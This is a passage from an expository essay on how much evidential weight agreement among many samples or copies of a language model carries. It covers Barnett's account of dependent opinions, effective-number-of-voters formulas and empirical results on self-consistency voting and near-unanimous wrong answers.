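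The users of method B may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone. Their opinions are therefore not *causally* dependent on one another. What matters, in Barnett's view, is that you could have known in advance that they would agree:

C's belief about a claim is *completely dependent* on B's if it is rational to be certain in advance that C would reach that belief, given that B reached hers.

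"In advance" means setting aside what C concluded. Otherwise every known opinion would count as predictable. Predictability also depends on what the observer knows. A reader who sees a thousand matching reviews of a product and believes a thousand customers wrote them couldn't have predicted the agreement. If the reader then learns that one model wrote them all at temperature zero, the reader should treat them as a single review, even though the reviews haven't changed.

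Copies at temperature zero fit the example closely, since they have no contact and yet we can predict the rest of the answers from the first. They are in one respect a purer case than the chicken-sexers, because no copy chose its weights. If we didn't already know how reliable the chicken-sexers' methods were, the fact that millions of people had chosen method B might be evidence for it, for the reason Coady gives. The number of copies doesn't provide even this indirect support.

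The example also shows that a large majority among copies can leave the answer uncertain when a different model disagrees. In the jury example, the copies' weights and prompt favour the right answer on 80% of questions, and each copy gives the favoured answer 90% of the time. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 copies say yes, and one copy of a second model with the same figures says no. If the two models' errors are independent given the truth, the thousand copies' answers multiply the odds of yes by 4, and the second model's answer divides them by 2.85. If the odds were even to begin with, the probability of yes is now 58%.

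### Copying with noise

At higher temperatures, we can no longer predict one copy's answer with certainty from another's. Barnett has a case like this too, in which Chad rolls a die before answering. On a six he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and on any other number he copies it. If Beth is right five times in six, Chad is right 72% of the time. He is fairly reliable, and we can't be certain what he will write. But once we have seen Beth's answer, we learn from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

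An opinion can therefore add nothing even if we couldn't have predicted it. Barnett explains this by dividing Chad's answer into information about Beth, which we already have, and information about the die, which is irrelevant. Goldman's formula gives the same result without this division, because Chad copies Beth with probability 5/6 whether she is right or wrong, which makes the ratio 1. Predictability is a good sign that an opinion adds nothing, but Goldman's condition is the more general test.

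Chad's paper is worthless only to someone who has seen Beth's, and Beth's is still useful to someone who has seen only Chad's. The comparison with sampling needs correcting because an observer who samples a model starts in the position of someone who has seen only Chad's paper. The first sample is a noisy copy of the model's modal answer, which corresponds to Beth's paper.

Suppose now that we can't see Beth's paper and that several students copy it, each with their own die. As with the copies in the jury example, the first few matching answers raise the probability that the answer is correct, but no number of them can raise it above a ceiling. Here the probability starts at 72%, and the ceiling is Beth's own accuracy, 83.3%. Each new paper helps only because it is further evidence of what Beth wrote. Once we find her paper, we can ignore all the others.

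An observer can sometimes read a language model's answer distribution directly. If the model answers yes or no in a single token, and the software reports the probability of each, one run is enough. A thousand samples would then add nothing, even though no one could predict which of them would be yes. When the software doesn't report these probabilities, or the answer comes after a long chain of reasoning, the observer has to estimate the distribution from samples.

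In another of Barnett's cases, Chad tosses a coin to decide whether to copy Anna or Beth, who work independently and are each right 90% of the time. Chad is also right 90% of the time, but his answer adds nothing once we have seen both of theirs. A critic might object that when Anna and Beth disagree, Chad's answer should count as independent evidence from someone who is right 90% of the time. It seems independent because he has a 50% chance of being right whatever else we learn. Barnett replies that this mixes two standpoints. Before we know that Anna and Beth disagree, Chad is 90% reliable but not independent, because learning that Anna is right would raise his chance of being right to 95%. Once we know that they disagree, he is independent but right only 50% of the time. Similarly, if an online service sends each request to one of two models at random, its reply adds nothing for someone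 who already knows how both models answer.

An opinion can also depend on a group without depending completely on any one member. In Barnett's example, Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right 93% of the time, more often than any of them. But her answer adds no information for someone who has already heard all three. The same is true of a copy that reads a panel's answers and reports the most common one. It may be the most accurate member of the panel, but counting it as another vote would count the others' answers twice.

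### Do copies that check their work count separately?

Lackey is right that scrutiny can give a dependent opinion some value as evidence. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it. Barnett points out that if Chad never changes an answer he has copied, we can still predict that he will agree, so his checking adds nothing. But suppose he has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake, and never changes a right answer. He is then certain to agree with Beth if she is right, but has only a 50% chance of agreeing if she is wrong. His agreement raises the odds that she is right from 5:1 to 10:1, and the probability from 83% to 91%.

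If ten students check Beth's answer in this way, and each has a separate 50% chance of spotting any given mistake, their approval raises the odds to 5,120 to 1. Suppose instead that ten copies of a model check the answer, and that half of Beth's mistakes are of a kind the model always catches and the other half are of a kind it always misses. Each copy then catches half of all mistakes, as each student does. The first copy's approval raises the odds to 10 to 1, but the other nine are then certain to approve as well, so their approval doesn't change the odds.

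A copy that checks an answer may do everything on Lackey's list, if a program can do such things at all. It can look for reasons to doubt the answer and compare it with what it has learned. But the other copies have learned the same things and look for the same reasons. Autonomy can explain why one check is worth something, but not how much a second check by the same model would add. That depends on how likely the second check is to miss an error that the first one missed.

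Real checks also involve sampling, so a second copy may catch a slip that the first one missed by chance. In an example from Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, you work out your share of a restaurant bill in your head and get $43. The mere fact that you got $43 shouldn't make you more confident in the answer, but it should if a reliable friend also gets $43. Another copy falls somewhere between you and the friend. It can reveal a random slip, but if the weights contain a false belief about how to divide a bill, it will probably make the same mistake, much as you would if you did the sum again.

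In another of Christensen's examples, a drug makes people reason badly about algebra while they feel as clear-headed as ever. Someone who has taken it can't find out whether it is working by redoing the algebra or by asking someone else who took it.

Many models now check their work before they answer. This may make each copy more accurate, but the accuracy we measure for one copy already includes that benefit. Barnett makes a similar point with a case where Chad doesn't check Beth's answer but first assesses whether she is reliable in general. Once we know he judged her reliable, his agreement with her answer adds nothing. Even if he were ill on the day of the exam and never saw her paper, his approval of her would still be a reason to trust her.

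Persuasion works in the same way. Barnett says that if Beth convinces Chad with an argument, we should ask how likely Chad was to accept it if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. When one copy persuades another, the answer depends on how well the model can recognise its own bad arguments.

### When agreement is only partly predictable

Most real opinions are neither completely dependent nor completely independent. Complete independence, in Barnett's sense, is the conditional independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes. Students who never copy may still lack it because of a common cause, such as a teacher who explained some topics well and others badly. Barnett suggests testing for it by counting how often Chad is right on the problems Beth got right. If he is right on five in six of them, the same as his overall rate, we have good reason to treat their answers as independent. The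 probability that they are right when they agree is then 25/26, or 96%.

More generally, if both are right five times in six and we know how often they are wrong together, we can calculate how much evidence their agreement provides. The table assumes we start at even odds and mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

| Relation between Beth and Chad | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
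|---|---|---|---|
| Chad always copies Beth | 16.7% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Chad copies Beth on half of the problems | 9.7% | 86.1% | 88.7% |
| Independent | 2.8% | 72.2% | 96.2% |
| Their strengths complement each other | 1.4% | 69.4% | 98.0% |
| They are never wrong together | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |

The students' agreement is stronger evidence when they agree less often. Barnett gives only ranges for the second row (83% to 96%) and the fourth (96% to 100%). The fourth row here assumes that the students are wrong together half as often as independent students would be. Barnett calls the dependence in the last two rows perverse, because these students agree *less* often than independent ones would. Two contrarians might behave like this, or two people with weaknesses in different areas.

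Partial dependence can also decide a tie. Suppose Beth and Chad give one answer, and two logicians who know every answer give the other. Each logician rolls a die and deliberately answers wrongly on a six, so they too are right five times in six. Barnett concludes that we should side with the logicians, because they are less likely to both roll a six than Beth and Chad are to make the same mistake when one sometimes copies the other. If Chad copies Beth half the time, the logicians' answer has a 76% probability of being correct.

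The same reasoning applies to degrees of confidence. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan describes three gamblers who bet on horse races with equal success. Two judge the horses by their appearance on the morning of the race, so they tend to win together, while the third uses a mathematical system. Mulligan's rule is to work out how likely each person's stated confidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, *given what the earlier people said*. This extends Goldman's calculation to any number of people.

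Mulligan uses the rule to criticise averaging people's confidence. If we start from even odds and two independent advisers are each rightly 80% confident, their agreement should make us 94% confident, but the average is still 80%. For copies that always report the same confidence, the average is about right, provided that the model is correct about 80% of the time when it reports 80%.

Copies that answer the same prompt separately can never be in the last two rows of the table. If a copy gets a question wrong with probability q, two copies both get it wrong with probability q². Over many questions, the average of q² is at least the square of the average of q. Two copies that are each wrong one time in six overall are therefore both wrong at least one time in 36, which is the figure for independent students. The rate is exactly one in 36 only if the copies have the same one-in-six chance of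 a mistake on every question.

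## How many independent voters are a thousand copies worth?

If two copies are each wrong one time in six, they are usually both wrong more often than one time in 36, because some questions are harder for the model than others. Statisticians express this excess as an intraclass correlation, r, and use it to calculate an effective number of voters, which is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as the group's. On some mathematics problems, a thousand copies are equivalent to about two independent voters by this measure. It describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right.

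### The correlation between two copies

The intraclass correlation, r, is the correlation between whether one copy answers a question correctly and whether another copy does, taken over a set of questions. It equals the probability that the second copy is right when the first is right, minus the probability that the second is right when the first is wrong. It is 1 if copies always succeed or fail together, and 0 if knowing whether one copy is right doesn't help predict whether another is.

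In the jury example, the weights and prompt favour the right answer on 80% of questions, and each copy gives the favoured answer 90% of the time. One copy is right on 74% of questions, and two copies are both right on 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 65%. When the first copy is right, the second is right 0.65/0.74 = 88% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second is right (0.74 − 0.65)/0.26 = 35% of the time. The difference between these two rates is r, about 0.53.

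### From two votes to a thousand

Score a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. If each of n voters is right with probability p, one vote has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of all the votes is the sum of their variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of voters. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, and each has a covariance of r × p(1 − p), so

variance of the number of right votes = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

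Dividing by n² gives the variance of the *share* of right votes:

variance of the share = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent voters who are equally competent, this variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

We can also write this as 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n). As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks toward zero but r stays the same, so the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. The last row of the table is the jury example.

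| r | 2 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters | 1,000 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.53 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 1.86 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

When r is 0.1, the tenth vote adds about 0.26 of an independent voter and the hundredth adds 0.008. When r is 0.4, those votes add 0.03 and 0.0004. Bay and Yearick show that once n is much larger than 1/r, the amount each further vote adds is roughly proportional to 1/n², so a vote that comes ten times later adds about a hundredth as much.

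### Villages and experts

The formula comes from survey statistics. Interviewers save travel time by visiting several households in the same village, but neighbours tend to resemble one another, so the tenth interview in a village usually adds less information than the first. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* measured this loss with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of n people, the design effect is 1 + (n − 1)r.

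Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975) calculated this correlation in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* for 30 to 40 variables in each of eight surveys from South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, Peru and the United States. It was near zero for characteristics spread evenly over a country and about 0.1 or 0.2 for those that differ a lot between places. A correlation of 0.1 in clusters of 50 interviews gives a design effect of 5.9, so each cluster is worth about 8.5 independent interviews.

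Kish and colleagues recommended carrying r from one survey to the next instead of the design effect, which depends on cluster size. But r could differ by a factor of 100 between variables in the same survey. A language model doesn't have a single r either, because r depends on the prompt and the set of questions as well as the weights.

The limit of 1/r applies to each cluster separately, so a survey can always learn more by visiting more villages. A thousand copies that answer one question form a single cluster, like a thousand interviews in one village.

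Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a similar problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Their sources, such as experts, give numerical estimates with correlated errors. They showed that a set of such sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". When all the correlations are equal, the equivalent number is again n/(1 + (n − 1)r), as Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*

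Broomell and Budescu also collected correlations between human experts. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies the figures were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If we put the medical figures into the formula, even an unlimited number of doctors would be worth only about 1.3 independent ones.

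That calculation is valid only if the correlations are between the experts' *errors*, a distinction Pivato (2017) stresses in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. Voters who are always right agree perfectly, but they have no errors to correlate. High agreement between experts therefore does not by itself show that consulting more of them is useless. The formula does apply to the small language models whose errors on numerical estimates correlated at 0.906, and any number of draws from one of them is worth at most 1.1 independent draws.

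### Independent on one question, correlated across many

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) write in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that independent samples have a correlation of zero "by construction", which would make a thousand copies worth a thousand voters. Bay and Yearick estimate correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for samples also drawn independently. Both can be right, because the first correlation is for a single fixed question and the second is measured across questions.

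In de Finetti's theorem, a number α is drawn at random, and each voter is then independently right with probability α. For copies of a model, drawing α amounts to drawing a question. If we don't know how hard the question is, one copy getting it right suggests that it is easy for the model, so the next copy is more likely to get it right too.

The covariance between two votes is then equal to the variance of α, so

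r = variance of α / (p(1 − p))

where p is the average of α. In the jury example, α is 0.9 on 80% of questions and 0.1 on the rest. Its variance is 0.1024, and dividing by 0.74 × 0.26 gives 0.53 again. If a model were right with probability 0.74 on *every* question, r would be zero, and its copies would satisfy Condorcet's theorem in full. The correlation comes entirely from differences in how well the model does on different questions.

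Bay and Yearick estimated r from logs, released by other researchers, in which two of Meta's Llama 3 models answered each problem in two mathematics benchmarks 10,000 times.

| Problems | Model | One sample is right | r between questions | Limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school (GSM8K) | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Grade-school (GSM8K) | Llama 3 70B | 93% | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Competition (MATH) | Llama 3 8B | 27% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
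| Competition (MATH) | Llama 3 70B | 48% | 0.61 | 1.6 |

For estimating a model's accuracy on problems of this kind, ten thousand answers to one problem are therefore worth about as much as one answer to each of two problems. If r is 0.5, treating 256 samples per problem as independent makes the error bars about eleven times too narrow. Bay and Yearick recommend using computing power on more problems instead of more samples. This advice assumes that the problems represent a wider class. Someone who wants to know only how the model does on those particular problems still gains precision from every extra sample.

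Once the question is fixed, the samples are almost independent. In the earlier log of 500 competition problems from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, differences between questions produced a correlation of 0.402 between samples, while differences between the five sessions produced a correlation of about 0.0007.

The within-question figure of 0.0007 matters for learning what the model tends to say. It means that a thousand samples from one session estimate the model's success rate on a question about as precisely as 590 samples from separate sessions. Those thousand samples are worth hundreds of independent voters as evidence of how the model tends to answer that question, but only about two as evidence of its accuracy on questions of that kind.

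All these models are old, and current ones would solve nearly all of the grade-school problems. Correlations for current models could be higher or lower. r rises if a model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate, because α moves closer to 0 or 1 on each question, and it falls if the model does about equally well on every question.

### When a correlated crowd still finds the truth

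Correlated votes do not always prevent a large majority from being right. If some pairs of voters are more closely correlated than others, the variance of the share becomes

(average variance of one vote)/n + ((n − 1)/n) × (average covariance between two voters)

The first term shrinks to zero as the group grows. If the average covariance also goes to zero, the share of right votes approaches the voters' average competence. The majority in a large enough group is then almost certain to be right, as long as this average stays above ½ by some fixed margin. Krishna Ladha proved a result of this kind for yes-or-no votes in 1992, and Pivato extended it to choices among many options, rankings and numerical estimates.

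Pivato applies the condition to social networks. Suppose each voter's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of 20 friends and zero with everyone else's. Among 1,001 voters, the average correlation is 0.01 and the effective number is 91. Among a million, the average correlation is 0.00001 and the effective number is about 91,000. The average falls because nearly all pairs of voters in the larger group are strangers, although friends' errors are just as correlated as before. If only directly connected people have correlated errors, the condition holds as long as the average number of connections grows more slowly than the population. It can also hold when voters discuss the question first, provided that nobody has too much influence on the discussion.

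Copies of a model fail the condition because every pair shares all the weights and the prompt, so the average correlation is the same for a million copies as for ten. Holding the question fixed would bring the covariance to zero, but the copies would then fail the competence requirement on some questions. Dietrich described this dilemma for juries.

### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of voters matches only the variance of the vote share. In the jury example it can't exceed 1.9. If it also described accuracy, we would expect the copies' majority to be right more often than one independent voter (74%) and less often than a majority of three (83%). The limit on the accuracy of the copies' majority is 80%, which falls between the two partly by luck.

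Bertalanič and Fortuna use a normal approximation to get from the effective number to the accuracy of the majority:

P(majority right) ≈ Φ( (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / effective number) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The approximation assumes the share of right votes follows a bell curve centered on p and calculates how much of the curve lies above one half. In the jury example, it gives Φ(0.24/0.32) = Φ(0.75), or 77%, which is close to the true 80%. It is also close for Bay and Yearick's log of the very small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time and r was 0.40, so the approximation predicts that a majority of samples will be right on about 21% of problems, compared with a measured 20%.

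Bertalanič and Fortuna report errors of up to about seven percentage points for teams of different models. The error can be far larger if a model's success rates fall into separate clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. The next table gives the limits for very large groups.

| Chance that one voter is right | Average | r | Effective number | Normal approximation | True accuracy of the majority |
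|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 80% of questions, 0.1 on the rest | 74% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 77% | 80% |
| 0.7 on 80% of questions, 0.3 on the rest | 62% | 0.11 | 9.2 | 77% | 80% |
| 0.99 on half of questions, 0.49 on the rest | 74% | 0.32 | 3.1 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.97 on half of questions, 0.51 on the rest | 74% | 0.27 | 3.6 | 85% | 100% |

The voters in the last two rows have almost the same abilities and nearly the same effective number. But as more voters are added, the majority ends up wrong on all the harder questions if each voter has a 0.49 chance of getting them right, and right on all of them if the chance is 0.51. This is because the majority's accuracy in the limit depends on how often α is above ½, while the effective number depends on how much α varies.

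The last row also shows that Ladha's and Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a crowd can fail it and still converge on the truth. According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), shared causes of error leave a vote with an error rate that adding voters can't remove exactly when those causes can push the group below chance. Kaniovski (2009) proved in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* that for juries of any size, there are voting patterns in which the correlation between pairs of jurors doesn't affect the majority's accuracy.

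The second row describes the copies from the jury example at a higher temperature, where they give the favoured answer only 70% of the time. A large majority of the copies is still right on the same 80% of questions. Each copy is less accurate and none has any new information, yet the effective number rises from 1.9 to 9.2. Random noise makes the votes less correlated, so someone who used the effective number as a measure of evidence could raise that number just by turning up the temperature.

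Other measures with similar names can give very different results. Bertalanič and Fortuna's main measure of effective team size measures how varied the answers are. It equals 2 raised to the power of the entropy of the answers in bits, so a unanimous group always counts as one, whether it is right or wrong. A thousand copies that split 970 to 30 count as 1.14.

The effective number doesn't give the odds that a claim is true either. In the jury example, one copy's yes multiplies the odds by 2.85. If a thousand agreeing copies counted as 1.9 independent voters, they would multiply the odds by 2.85 to the power of 1.9, or about 7. They actually multiply the odds by 4, as about 1.3 independent voters would. At the higher temperature, one yes multiplies the odds by only 1.63, but treating the copies as 9.2 independent voters would give a factor of about 90, when the correct factor is still 4.

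## What do extra samples add in practice, and is unanimity a sign of truth?

The most common practical use of agreement among copies is self-consistency, which takes a vote among samples of one model. The Google researchers who introduced it had a model write several chains of reasoning for the same question, and found that a vote on the final answers was more accurate than a single chain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) notes that those early gains came on benchmarks where models already did fairly well. Logs from later models show similar gains. Bay and Yearick report that voting on grade-school mathematics problems raised accuracy from 77% to 87% for Llama 3 8B and from 93% to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

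### How an answer wins with a minority of the votes

Voting helps most when a model's mistakes are spread over many different answers. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers. Among 64 samples, the correct answer gets about 19 votes and each wrong answer gets only four or five, so the vote is right about 99% of the time, even though most of the samples are wrong.

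This happens often in real logs. In the log of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.2 1B, the very small model, got most of its attempts right on only 20% of the problems, but Bay and Yearick found that its most frequent answer was right on 45%. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came on problems where most samples were wrong.

### Why the vote stops improving

More samples make the vote converge on the model's modal answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose that, on a given question, the modal answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability. Once every share differs from its probability by less than half of p₁ − p₂, the modal answer has the most votes, so the probability that it wins approaches 1 as samples are added.

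As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% on questions where the model's most likely (modal) answer is correct and zero on all others, even those the model often answers correctly. Over a whole set of questions, accuracy approaches the share whose modal answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

The table shows how often the vote is right in the example above and in a second case, where the correct answer still has a 30% probability but one wrong answer has 40%.

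| Answer distribution | 1 sample | 64 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer 30%, ten mistakes at 7% each | 30% | about 99% | almost 100% |
| Correct answer 30%, one mistake at 40%, the rest scattered | 30% | about 17% | under 0.01% |

In the second case, a single sample is the best choice.

For the very small model, the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. But the correct answer appeared among the 256 attempts on 88% of the problems. A developer who can check answers mechanically, for example by running a program against tests, could use many of those correct answers. Someone who has only the vote tally can't tell which answers are correct.

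How many samples the vote needs depends on how close the contest is. For questions with two possible answers, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard bound:

P(vote misses the modal answer) ≤ exp(−2md²)

where m is the number of samples and d is the distance between the modal answer's probability and ½. If the model favours one answer by 70 to 30, this guarantees that 64 samples miss it less than 1% of the time. If it favours one answer by only 55 to 45, the same guarantee takes about a thousand samples. So the last several hundred votes mostly settle questions on which the model has almost no preference.

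### Voting can hurt on most questions and still help on average

Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered every question at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples with that of one sample. Bahuguna preregistered the study, fixing the predictions before analysing the 151 questions used to test them. One prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of those questions.

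It did so on 60% of them for Qwen and 66% for Llama, compared with 57% and 66% of all 198 questions. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

The two results are compatible because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time but gives a particular wrong answer more often. Voting over many samples then lowers its accuracy on that question from 20% to about 0%. If the correct answer is instead the most common one, at 40%, voting raises accuracy to about 100%. One such gain of 60 points offsets three such losses. Voting may therefore improve overall accuracy across many questions even if it lowers accuracy on most of them.

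These are weak models on a hard test, and Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing. A stronger model's most common answer is correct on more questions, so voting should reduce accuracy on fewer questions, but the model also makes fewer errors that voting could fix.

### What is left to fix in stronger models

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave the Law School Admission Test to eight models that reason before answering, and took five samples per question. The official test had 77 questions and was released after the developers had collected the models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scored 97.4% both with its first answers and with a vote among all five samples. Ku concludes that the errors of leading models are deterministic, and that a model that misses a question typically gives the same wrong answer all five times.

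Ku's larger set of 1,037 older questions doesn't quite support this. GPT-5's first answers missed about 28 of them, and the vote corrected 18 without making any right answer wrong, leaving about ten errors. GPT-5 can't have made the same mistake all five times on those 18, so Ku's description can fit at most the ten or so remaining errors, about a third of the original ones.

The same figures show that unanimity was informative on this test. All five answers agreed on about 962 of the 1,037 questions, and at most ten of these can have been wrong. The odds that an answer was right were thus about 36 to 1 for a single sample and at least 95 to 1 for a unanimous five. (The models may have seen these older questions in training, although the leading ones scored about as well on the new test.)

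Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on 172 questions about short videos. The answers were never visible on screen, so the model had to infer them. The three runs scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%, and their majority vote scored 77.4%. The vote was less than one percentage point below the average of the three runs, a difference of fewer than two questions. Saluru takes this as evidence that voting can hurt because the runs share mistakes, but with so small a difference it is safer to conclude that voting had little effect.

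### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Leading models now usually write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that longer reasoning makes mistakes less varied, even though there are more places to go wrong.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually means comparing different weights and training data too. Althoubi avoided this by using Qwen3 models, which have a switch that turns reasoning on or off while the weights stay the same. Two sizes of the model answered each question in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers, picked at random, are identical:

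C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, nₐ is how many of them give the wrong answer a, and the sum is over each distinct wrong answer. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them identical and the other two each unique, C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, the average of C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on competition mathematics and from 0.61 to 0.74 on the GPQA questions. On the mathematics problems, reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers from 542 to 334.

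This could partly have been a selection effect, because reasoning removes many errors and those that remain might come from questions with one especially likely wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes made at least two errors. The result held in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

Concentrated errors make voting less effective, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which they matter. The share of questions that the Qwen3 models got right less than half the time fell from 37% with reasoning off to 14% with it on. In competition mathematics, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

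Althoubi also weighted the samples by signals such as answer length or token probabilities. Weighting did not do significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The weighted and plain votes nearly always gave the same answer.

### How often a near-unanimous answer is wrong

Answers that 95 out of 100 copies agree on are wrong much more often for some models and tasks than for others.

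*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 graduate students took 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The answer they agreed on was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Ding also sampled several Claude models ten times on each of 48 of the questions. The table combines these results with Bahuguna's for the two small models. The last column shows how much knowing that agreement is high changes the odds that the vote is right.

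| Model, on GPQA Diamond | Agreement of at least | Vote right overall | Vote right at that agreement | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 80% | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 37% | 53% | 1.9 |
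| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 31% | 29% | 0.9 |

High agreement was weak evidence that most of these models were right, and no evidence for Llama. It was less informative for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus than for the smaller models in the same families. GPT-4.1's samples agreed strongly on about three quarters of the questions and Opus's on 88%, so strong agreement couldn't separate the questions they got right from those they got wrong.

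These percentages have several limitations. A few of the GPQA questions seem to have the wrong answer listed as correct, which makes the models look less accurate than they are. The Claude figures come from very few questions. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of GPT-4.1 they used, though Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version and got similar levels of agreement and accuracy.

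Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer stayed the same in content on only 56% of the questions. A unanimous vote for option C may therefore partly reflect a bias toward that position.

On the law school test, by contrast, GPT-5's unanimous answers were right at least 99% of the time. Much of the difference comes from how often the models are right overall. If a model is nearly always right on such questions, both a unanimous answer and a single answer are very likely to be right.

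In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on general-knowledge and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

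As models improve, then, a larger share of their remaining errors may be unanimous. Unanimous answers need not become less reliable, because larger models also give unanimous correct answers to more questions. The proportion of unanimous answers that are wrong can therefore fall even if the number of wrong ones stays the same. Tan and colleagues counted the errors, which isn't enough to show whether that proportion falls.

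They also tested whether existing methods could detect the errors. One method groups a model's samples by meaning and treats disagreement as a warning. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from Llama 3.1 8B to science questions, it ranked the incorrect one as more doubtful 88% of the time when the error was inconsistent, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the error was self-consistent. This is expected because self-consistent errors are defined as errors the samples agree on.

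A small classifier that read the model's internal activations did better. Across four models, it ranked self-consistent errors correctly in 75% to 86% of such comparisons when it was trained and tested on the same kind of question. The activations contained some information about these errors that the votes did not. However, the researchers needed questions with known answers to train the classifier.

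### What the vote share reveals

One sample gives an answer. A thousand samples also show how strongly the model favours it, which is the main thing they add.

When a model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities from a single run don't show how much its answers vary between runs. Bahuguna looked at samples from Qwen2.5 7B that disagreed with the most frequent answer to their question. In a typical one, the model still favored its chosen option over the next most likely option by at least 780 million to one. The reasoning had probably settled the answer by then, and the uncertainty came from which reasoning the model wrote.

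Whether the vote share is also evidence of truth depends on calibration. Vote shares are well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% of the votes are right about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1's vote shares were poorly calibrated on GPQA Diamond, where its most frequent answer had 89% of the votes on average but was right 48% of the time.

An observer who knows this can treat a near-unanimous answer from GPT-4.1 to such a question as 52% likely to be right. That correction works only for similar questions, with the same model and at the same temperature.

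No correction can help if right and wrong answers receive similar vote shares, but on competition mathematics their shares differed. When Althoubi compared a right answer with a wrong one from the smaller Qwen3 model, the right answer had more agreement about 92% of the time with reasoning on and 95% with it off. Agreement can therefore range from a good guide to a nearly useless one, depending on the kind of question.

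Even where the vote share is informative, a modest number of samples is enough to estimate it well. If the true share is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with ten samples, 6 with fifty and 1.3 with a thousand. Bahuguna sorted the questions into three bands of agreement, each 25 points wide, and going from fifty samples to a thousand would rarely move a question to a different band.

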